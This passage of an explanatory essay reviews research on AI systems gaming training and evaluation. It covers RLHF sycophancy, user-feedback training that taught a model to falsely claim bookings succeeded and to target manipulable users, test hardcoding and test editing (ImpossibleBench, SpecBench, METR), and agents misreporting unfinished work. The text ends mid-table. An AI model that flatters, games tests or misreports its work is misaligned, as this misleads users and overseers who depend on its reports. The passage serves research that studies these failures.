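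*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original authors. They say cutting off long text is common in training software, and that they withheld the passage deliberately because real raters can't check long documents in limited time. They still say the misleading behaviour was unintended.

The human results show that people approve more wrong answers from a model whose training rewarded persuasive arguments and gave it little chance to be right. That could matter on hard-to-check tasks, where a rater may lack the information needed to check an answer, much like the reward model without the passage. But the reading results don't show that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the answer is available and the reward model can check it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern in a test of shopping advice. After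 RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and technically true but misleading statements became more common.

### Training on feedback from users

Unlike paid annotators, who usually judge responses to someone else's question, users judge responses to their own, and the model often has some information about them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model trains on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users, and the main model in training was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training.

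In one of four situations, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the failure. Users tended to react badly when told of an error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In the other three, it learned to encourage harmful habits that users wanted to indulge, to play down the risks of actions they were considering, and to agree with their political views, however extreme. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

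Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations "gameable", meaning that harmful responses could win their approval. The model learned to identify these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while treating the others appropriately. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) did not change. An average over all users can hide such behaviour almost completely.

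Attempts to prevent it had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, and in the booking task it stopped the model from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded. But the model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at catching.

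The experiment shows what training on this kind of feedback can do, but not how often real users give it. Williams and colleagues simulated all their users and acknowledge that some of the reactions were unrealistic. There seem to be no independent replications. The targeting also doesn't show whether the model had a proxy goal, since it could have learned a separate habit for each group.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a milder case with real users. It compared three versions of a chatbot that gave different weights to the predicted chance of a "Love" reaction, testing each on at least a million prompts. Versions that gave it more weight received more Love reactions, but the version that gave it the most also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to a friendly goodbye.

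### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a commercial product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one example Lambert gives, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful". By 27 April, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

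OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also found that the model's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

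The checks before release missed the problem for a related reason. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the signals from users were positive. The trial could show whether users approved of the model but not whether their approval had become a worse guide to quality. Training had also used their approval, so the trial results could easily be wrong in the same way as the training signal.

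In this early account, OpenAI describes the thumbs-up reward as a likely contributor among several changes made at once, but reports no experiment that removes one change at a time. The account is good evidence that user approval can mislead a company in both training and testing, but weaker evidence about how much of the flattery came from any one reward.

### How a bias in ratings grows

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who analysed human preference data collected by Anthropic and found that raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out when training on such a preference makes a model more sycophantic.

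In the ideal case, RLHF with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model multiplies the probability of each response by e^(kr), where r is the reward and k is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. Agreement then rises to 54% at k = 1 and 76% at k = 2. If the starting model agreed only 1% of the time, agreement would rise to just 2.7% at k = 1, so the same training produces much less sycophancy in a model that rarely gives way to users.

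Optimisation can increase agreement even when corrections score higher on average. Suppose every correction earns 1 point, while 95% of agreeing responses earn 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, earn 4, so that agreement averages 0.2. Starting again from 30% agreement, weak optimisation (k = 0.5) reduces it to 26%, but stronger optimisation raises it to 37% at k = 1 and 90% at k = 2, because it favours the few responses with very high scores. A developer who tested for sycophancy early in training could wrongly conclude that the reward was safe.

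Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often favoured agreement, and that this predicted the direction in which behaviour changed. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. This penalty does not remove the sycophancy the starting model already had, which may be considerable. The 2026 summary of Sharma's work cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. This maximum does not describe a typical model.

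### Model judges and persuasive writing

Replacing human raters with models removes some human weaknesses but adds others. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained language models on tasks with no answer key, using other models as judges. Models trained with judges that reasoned before giving a verdict scored better with a separate "gold-standard" judge. But with enough training, a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B learned patterns that earned high scores from much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. A judge may be stronger than the model it scores and still have weaknesses that training can find by trial and error, so even a high score from the gold-standard judge doesn't prove that the work is good.

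Since the Wen study, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, have compared AI systems with several groups of people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. On policy questions, elite debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Conversations with professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and those with an AI system raised it by 21.3 pence.

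The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Readers' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human reply length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

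The systems in these experiments had instructions to persuade survey participants, who were giving their opinions rather than checking a piece of work. The experiments therefore show that the systems can persuade people, but not that they tend to do so with raters. The effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. But a rating takes effect at once, so if a rater approves a report because it contains dozens of confident claims, training will strengthen that style even if the rater has doubts the following week.

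### Can better raters fix this?

Developers can train raters, pay them for accuracy and give them better tools. In the study by Wen and colleagues, experienced programmers earned bonuses for correct verdicts but still made more mistakes when judging the trained model's work than the original model's, although they spent slightly longer on it (558 seconds instead of 540). Ten minutes is not long to find a subtle bug, however, and the study didn't test whether more time or greater expertise would have helped.

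Giving raters more time for each comparison adds many hours of work at the scale of training. OpenAI needed about 900 comparisons to teach its simulated robot a backflip, which took a person less than an hour. An expert who spent an hour on each would need 900 hours. At that rate, the 100,000 comparisons in the over-optimisation experiment would take one person about 50 years of full-time work. Careful experts can still correct a reward that takes less human time to produce, or check a sample of its scores.

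Giving raters the right information may help more than paying them better. Adding white lines to the scene solved the problem with the robot hand. In the re-run by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy rose from near chance to 72% when both the model and its judge had access to the full passage. This approach works when developers know which fact is missing and can supply it, but they may be unable to do either on a hard-to-check task.

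AI assistance is meant to help in those cases. Wen and colleagues list methods in which models criticise an answer, write test cases, break a task into smaller parts, or debate each other in front of a judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led judges to more truthful answers. Their result suggests that persuasive ability is less of a problem when an equally able opponent can challenge each claim. Nobody did this in the Hackenburg conversations. However, Wen and colleagues note that most studies of assistance had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. They name 2022 work on AI-written critiques by William Saunders and colleagues as an exception. An assistant that helps with ordinary mistakes may help less against a model that was rewarded in training for getting errors past it.

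Better raters also need the authority to change a decision. Expert testers of GPT-4o noticed that something was wrong, but OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than the approval of ordinary users. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would block a release over such doubts even when user trials looked good.

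## Passing tests

A model whose goal is to pass tests writes whatever code it expects will pass the visible checks, which are those it can read or run while it works, such as the two hundred stored queries for the search page. A confident closing message might win over a human rater, but it doesn't affect test results. However, an agent can run the test suite after every change and keep adjusting the code until everything passes.

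A helpful model also tries to make the tests pass, because the user nearly always wants that. The goals of helping the user and passing the tests lead to different code when the tests can pass without the feature working, or when a test is wrong and only a wrong program can pass it.

### What a test suite samples

A unit test runs one piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A test of the search page might search for "red mug" and fail unless the page returns the four red mugs in the shop. This test covers only one of the searches that customers might type.

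Tests can leave much of even a tiny program's behavior unchecked. Suppose a function takes a whole number from 1 to 10 and answers yes or no. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of answers. If tests cover seven of the numbers, eight patterns pass, and only one of them is right. If the function takes numbers up to 100, about 10²⁸ patterns (2⁹³) pass the same seven tests, and still only one is right.

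Nobody picks programs at random from such a list, so ordinary testing works better than these numbers suggest. If a bug affects 1% of searches and the engineer draws her two hundred queries at random, the page passes them all with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. This calculation doesn't hold when the queries leave out a kind of input. If none of them contains an apostrophe, they can't reveal that the page crashes on every apostrophe. The calculation also doesn't hold when the agent can read the queries, because it can then write code that is right on those and wrong on everything else.

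*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, that involved sending a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches (proposed code changes) passed even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

The Django task belongs to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, graded with the projects' own tests. Yu and colleagues had language models write plausible but wrong patches, and then write extra tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had originally passed, or about 20%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Language models also helped decide what counted as wrong, so some rejections may be mistakes. *Veritas* (2026) found that for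 36 of 106 tasks in another benchmark, DeepSWE, the tests all still passed when one block of changes was removed from the reference solution.

Agents on SWE-bench Verified do not see the tests that grade them, so most of the wrong patches are probably ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. Wrong patches become far more common when a program searches for a fix using little besides the tests. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studied two repair systems from before the era of language models, which tried large numbers of small edits to faulty programs. Among the edits examined for 69 bugs, wrong patches that passed every test typically outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one. For one project with a test suite about ten times larger than the others, the ratio was only tens to one.

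Long and Rinard concluded that repair systems need information besides the tests to find the correct patch. A language model can get such information from the request and the surrounding code. But if its only goal is to pass the tests, it has no reason to use this information once they pass.

### Ways of passing without doing the task

Some ways of passing tests suggest intent more strongly than others. Code whose features work separately but not together suggests it least, because programmers make this kind of mistake even when they aren't thinking about the tests. Suppose the search page has separate tests for filtering by price and for moving to the next page of results. Both pass, but a customer who filters the results and then moves to the next page loses the filter.

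Special-casing, in which the agent writes a general search but adds a rule for the input in one test, is more suspicious. For example, the agent might return a fixed list for "red mug" because the general search keeps missing one of the mugs. Real programs contain legitimate exceptions, so a reviewer has to ask whether the rule would make sense to someone who had never seen the test.

Hardcoding goes further and leaves out the general search. The program stores the expected results for all two hundred queries and looks them up. This is hard to do by accident, because the agent has to collect the test inputs and build something useless to a customer who types anything else.

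Altering the tests usually suggests the most intent. The agent might delete a failing query, change the expected list of products, or tamper with the code that compares results with that list. But developers often update outdated tests, and an agent that changes a test and says so may have thought the test was wrong. There are fewer innocent explanations if the user told the agent to leave the tests alone and it changes them anyway, then reports that everything passes.

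This order concerns intent in a single case, which isn't enough to show that an agent has a proxy goal. Even an agent that knowingly stores answers may be following a rote habit from training.

### SpecBench: features alone and in combination

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of large programs. Its 30 tasks ranged from a reader for a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to the core of an operating system, with about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a written specification, some starter code and visible tests that each covered a single feature. Hidden tests combined the same features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests covered joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test might combine all three in one query.

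The specification told the agent that the finished program would have to handle such combinations, and the reference solutions pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues then calculated

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The study included about 2,000 trials with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and an open-source agent running several other models. In each trial, an outer search program repeatedly prompted the agent for improvements. Two of the three search methods favoured the version with the best visible score.

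Visible scores came close to 100% for nearly every model, but hidden scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between the two, which only a tenth of trials exceeded, grew by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. On that trend, going from the smallest task to the largest would add about 50 points. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, code size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor predictor of the gap in any particular trial.

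Stronger models, as measured by a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods. More rounds of search did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

In the most blatant case, the task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into a form a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a table. Its own 2,900-line "compiler" recognised each test program and produced the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

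Earlier in the same trial, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Codex also wrote the table, but the search program selected it over the real compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests. Reinforcement learning on the visible score could favour the table in much the same way.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, the features did not share information. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this failure was not deliberate.

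### Is the gap just inability?

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", reasoning that a genuine solution would pass both sets of tests. An agent that sincerely tries to build the whole system but fails can also have a gap. Suppose every feature works alone, and each pair of features has a 90% chance of working together, independently of the other pairs. A hidden test that combines four features depends on six pairs, so it passes with probability 0.9⁶, or about 53%. An honest agent with this level of skill would have a gap of about 47 points. With six features, there would be 15 pairs and a gap of about 79 points. The gap can therefore grow with the size of the system even if the agent's aims stay the same.

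The smaller gaps of stronger models fit this explanation. So does a separate test by Zhao and colleagues of a 186,000-line C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without using SpecBench. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points with no sign of faking. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that it compiled when it should have rejected them, because the large test suite that guided its development didn't cover such errors. The measure can also err in the other direction, since a program that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests and has a gap of zero.

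In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues came closer to separating inability from a lack of incentive by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. If an agent had been able to make the features work together but had no reason to, the gap should have closed. It fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several others. The tasks with little change suggest inability. The database result is harder to interpret because the added tests gave an agent that cared only about visible tests a reason to handle combinations, but they also let an honest agent see bugs it had missed.

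*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives more evidence that large projects remain hard for agents. Agents had to carry out 5 to 15 requests in a row on the same code, often with public checks to run along the way, and hidden tests graded most of the work. The strongest of nine models completed every step in only 18.5% of attempts. Failing agents often stopped early, after checking their work only against their own expectations. The limits of their ability therefore can't explain every failure, but stopping early could reflect overconfidence as easily as a wish to appear finished.

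SpecBench is therefore good evidence that passing visible tests is a poor indicator of whether a large program works, but weak evidence about the reason. The table of stored outputs is the exception. Codex had already written a partly working compiler, so inability might explain why it looked for a shortcut, but not why it presented a lookup table as a compiler.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

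*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed much of this ambiguity by changing tests so that no correct program could pass them. In its simplest example, which later experiments adapted, the user asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, but a test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. An agent that passes must have broken the specification, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

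ImpossibleBench altered 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short programming problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. Each task had two altered versions. One changed a single expected result, while the other kept the original test and added a copy that contradicted it. The agents could read and edit the test files and try again after a failure. Their instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

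GPT-5, the best-performing model in the experiment, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the contradictory tasks and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much less common on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed result. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also used special cases, gave different answers to repeated calls, or redefined what it meant for two values to be equal.

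These results don't show why the agents chose to pass the tests rather than follow the specification. An agent might take the test as a better statement of what the user wants. In one task, the user asked for code that no longer relied on outdated option names, but the altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test, citing backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

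Cheating also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate ranged from 1% to 92%. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the specification and pass all tests, which is impossible and arguably encourages it to pass them by any means. With the words about passing all tests removed, GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The strictest prompt, which told the agent to stop and not to shape its code around faulty tests, reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

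Zhong and colleagues also let agents flag an error in the task for a person, which ended the attempt. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, this option reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1. An agent whose only goal was to pass would not give up its chance of passing by flagging an error. The result is therefore evidence against a strong, single-minded goal of passing tests in GPT-5 and o3, although a model might also flag errors to gain evaluators' approval. A tendency to keep going until the tests pass, unless the instructions offer another way to finish, would explain the results about as well.

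### What a pass says about ability

People also use test scores to judge what models can do, and a pass can mislead them even if the agent never saw the tests. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 patches by five AI models. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. All the patches in the main comparison had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

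The maintainers also reviewed patches by human developers that their projects had accepted years before, and this time they accepted only 68%. METR therefore treated 68% as the best score a model could expect and scaled the models' results accordingly. On that scale, the share of patches that maintainers would accept was on average 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even allowing for their inconsistency. Some patches broke other code or failed to fix the problem, but others had only poor style, so the shortfall does not measure how often the code was wrong. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the agents, unlike human developers, could not revise their patches after feedback.

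A larger problem arises when a model passes in ways the evaluator never intended. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same agent setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. In some attempts, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

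The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of these treatments shows how the model would have performed without cheating. Counting the attempts as failures assumes it could not have completed those tasks honestly, while counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model at this level. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. The lowest puts the model roughly level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6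 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and the highest is about 24 times larger. METR relied partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says that OpenAI's review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions.

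The model's motive does not matter for measurement. In its guidance on cheating in evaluations, NIST, the US standards agency, judges a solution by whether it violates the evaluator's intent. A high cheating rate can therefore ruin a measurement without proving that the model has a proxy goal, and METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks also affect the rate. Still, inability explains these cases less easily than it explains most SpecBench gaps, because the model had to work out how to reach hidden information.

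### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of about 82 tasks, which is 59.4% of those audited and 16% of the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one suite failed any program that lacked a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description omitted.

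An agent may still pass such tests if it has seen the solution before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the task description did not spell out, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered this setting from a later version of Django. It therefore passed by using its memory of the published code as well as programming skill.

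OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew its recommendation in July after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The problems included tests that were too strict and tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. Human reviewers identified insufficient test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review led by AI agents did so in 4.1%.

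METR's study of maintainers found less of this problem. Of the 27 tasks whose failed patches were reviewed, only one had a valid patch among them. That sample is small, and maintainers also judge style, so they might reject a patch for another reason even if the tests were wrong to fail it. OpenAI also chose tasks that models often failed, and flawed tests are probably more common in those than in the benchmark as a whole.

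Defects in tests can be mistaken for failures by the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a study of agents rebuilding old software, describes 28 defects in its own automated checks. Twenty-four rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers at first blamed the model in all but one case.

An agent that can read a faulty test is in the same position as the agents in ImpossibleBench. If the search page's saved list of products includes a mug the shop no longer sells, a helpful agent leaves the mug out and tells the engineer that the list is wrong, while an agent whose goal is to pass the test puts it back. A developer who uses such tests as a training reward rewards the agent for putting the mug back but not for the helpful response.

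## Reporting success

A model whose goal is to report success tries to make its work appear successful in the account of that work, which might be a closing message, a status field, a log or a long write-up. It does good work when that is the easiest way to get a favorable account, but it has no reason to correct an account that makes the work look better than it is.

This goal overlaps with pleasing raters, because raters often read the model's account of its work. But if a rater rewarded candour, a model that aims for high ratings would admit a failure, while one that aims to report success would still try to make the failure look like a success.

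Changing a report takes almost no effort. A model needs only one sentence to claim that a C compiler works, but to fake one in SpecBench, Codex had to collect the outputs of the test programs and write 2,900 lines of code.

The report may also be all that anyone reads. Suppose an agent changes 6,000 lines of the search page's code overnight. At 300 lines an hour, the engineer would need 20 hours to review the changes, but she can read the closing message in a minute. If she reviews one job in twenty and catches 80% of the fakes in those, her detection probability is 0.04. In the small model of faking, that is too low to deter an agent whose attempt has already failed. Even with a penalty of 3 and half credit for an honest admission, she would need a detection probability above 0.125.

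### Four kinds of false report

Suppose the agent rewrites the page's database query. It times one search, which takes 400 milliseconds instead of 900, and finds that 12 of the 200 stored queries now return the wrong products. An honest message would mention both the faster search and the 12 failed queries.

The agent lies if it writes that all two hundred queries return the right products, because it has seen that some don't. It misleads by omission if it gives the new loading time but doesn't mention the wrong results. It overstates if it claims that every search is now more than twice as fast, because it timed only one. It sincerely reports a false belief if, unknown to the agent, its timing tool measured a stored copy of the page and customers still wait 900 milliseconds.

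The engineer would need different evidence to find each of these. She could find the lie in the agent's log, which records the failed queries. Checking the message sentence by sentence wouldn't reveal the omission, since every sentence could be true. She would have to time the page herself to discover the false belief, and asking the agent wouldn't help.

An agent with a proxy goal can still make a sincere report. If it expects the stored queries to fail, it could avoid running them and then truthfully say that it knows of no problems.

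### Greenblatt's observations

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) describes all of this except the clear, deliberate lie. It is based mostly on his work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 regularly claimed to have finished when it had left parts undone. In its messages, it listed everything it had done, sometimes with check marks, and played down or left out what it had skipped. It tended to skip the harder parts, especially when it was hard to tell whether they were complete.

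In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for a slow operation. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. The model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the conversion, the model said it hadn't. Another time, a model ran a script to set up new computers, saw error messages showing that it had failed, and reported that the task was done.

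The models also stopped early. Opus 4.5 often finished just before it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Opus 4.6, whose window is five times as large, tended to stop when the window was roughly half to two-thirds full. When a reviewer model pointed out missing work, the agents sometimes blamed time limits that did not exist. Greenblatt's system let an agent exit only by printing a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist, and agents sometimes printed the statement when it was false.

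Greenblatt saw more outright cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, although he had also begun to give the models harder tasks. In one project, several agents tried different ways to raise a score, and one of them cheated blatantly. The model that merged their work described the approaches without clearly flagging the cheating, and he wasted time tuning the result. When he asked, the model immediately said that one approach had cheated. On some kinds of very hard task, he saw cheating well over half the time.

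Greenblatt found that having a second model review the work helped. But the reviewers sometimes believed misleading write-ups, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. A run in which the agent cheated and exaggerated could look better to a reviewer than one that had accomplished more. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to softer reviews. An agent can therefore get a better verdict by changing the write-up or the reviewer's instructions, without improving the work.

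These are one person's observations, influenced somewhat by what other users told him. He often runs agents unsupervised for long periods on tasks near the limit of their ability, and he expects far fewer problems when a person works closely with a model on ordinary software. In many of his examples, he found it hard to tell misleading behaviour from lack of ability.

Greenblatt says he has not seen Anthropic's models lie directly and in an obviously intentional way, yet he calls the false exit statement "clearly a lie". The two remarks are compatible if the statement was plainly false but the model's intention was unclear. For instance, the model may have treated the required sentence as a command that ends the session rather than a claim about its work.

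### Apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt calls this pattern apparent-success-seeking. It is broader than the goal of reporting success, because a misleading report is only one way to appear successful. For example, Greenblatt noticed that models tended to write narrow tests they could be confident of passing and were reluctant to test whether a whole program worked.

Greenblatt thinks the tendency comes mainly from reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. Suppose a research task has a difficult final part, and the grader takes off one point for any failure it notices. If an honest attempt fails visibly half the time, the model loses 0.5 points on average. If the model silently skips the part and the grader notices only 20% of the time, it loses 0.2 points on average. If it admits that the part is missing, it always loses the full point. Training on these scores reinforces silent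 skipping, even though nobody intended to reward it. He suggests that training may also have favoured early stopping, either because graders penalised long responses or because attempts that ran out of context failed.

He attributes most of the behaviour to a mixture of motivations and habits that did well in training, combined with something like motivated reasoning, rather than to deliberate sabotage. He does not think the models pursue apparent success as a single, coherent goal. This is his best guess. His observations show what the models did, but they are weak evidence about the cause because he did not compare models trained with different graders. He expects the more noticeable forms to improve fairly soon, which a later section discusses.

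### Reports in everyday and research work

In August 2026, a developer described asking a coding assistant, during ordinary work, to add a few new examples to the instructions of a small classifier, a program that used a language model to sort inputs into categories. The assistant instead copied failing cases from the test set. The classifier then passed many of those cases because its instructions now contained the answers.

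The developer then recreated the situation with a spam filter and asked four models, 20 times each, to add about ten new examples to the filter's instructions. The prompt included the test messages. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied any of the test messages, although Sonnet 5 wrote some examples that closely followed their pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro copied in 11 runs and Qwen3-coder in 15. The models disclosed the copying in only 2 of those 26 runs. When the developer complained and asked for replacements, the models copied again in 5 of the 26 runs, and one model described the copied messages as "genuinely new".

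Every model received the complaint, including those that had copied nothing, and neither GPT-5 nor Sonnet 5 ever disputed it. A model that admits a fault under questioning may therefore just be agreeing with the user. This matters less for Greenblatt's examples, because he could confirm that work was missing or a script had failed. The experiment covers only one small task, so it shows that undisclosed shortcuts can occur in everyday requests but gives little idea of how common they are.

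Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that agents reported much more honestly on much harder work. They took the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. Researchers who had written the original papers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

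The graders criticised the choice of data and experiments, the reasoning and the writing. In one paper, the agent tested a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could work. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The conclusion overstated the evidence, but the agent may have believed it.

The rejections are not evidence of false reporting. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no experiments or data that the agents had hidden or misrepresented to make a paper more convincing. The agents started with more attractive claims and dropped them when the results were negative. At the original deadline, they submitted drafts and reported that their own review had rated the work a "Weak Reject". Helper agents invented or misrepresented results on five occasions, but the main agent, which had been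 told to double-check their work, caught every one. In a further run, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one.

The agents did show milder forms of what Greenblatt describes. In their final reports, both cited a favourable verdict from the most lenient AI review tool, although the other tools were far less positive. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

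This is evidence against the idea that long, hard-to-check work always leads to misleading reports. But it comes from only a few runs, and the agents worked under unusually close oversight. They knew the papers would be judged against a conference's review criteria, received repeated critical reviews, and had instructions to verify their helpers' results. Opus 4.8 is also newer than the models Greenblatt used, so the honest reporting could reflect the oversight, a change in the model, or both.

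### What developers measure

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, and reports that the earlier model o3 sometimes claimed to have completed tasks when it hadn't. To reduce such deception in GPT-5's reasoning version, OpenAI trained it on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. This corresponds to giving credit for an honest failure in the small model.

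The table compares deception rates in tests reported in OpenAI's system cards. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, ran the last test.

| Test | Newer model | Earlier models |
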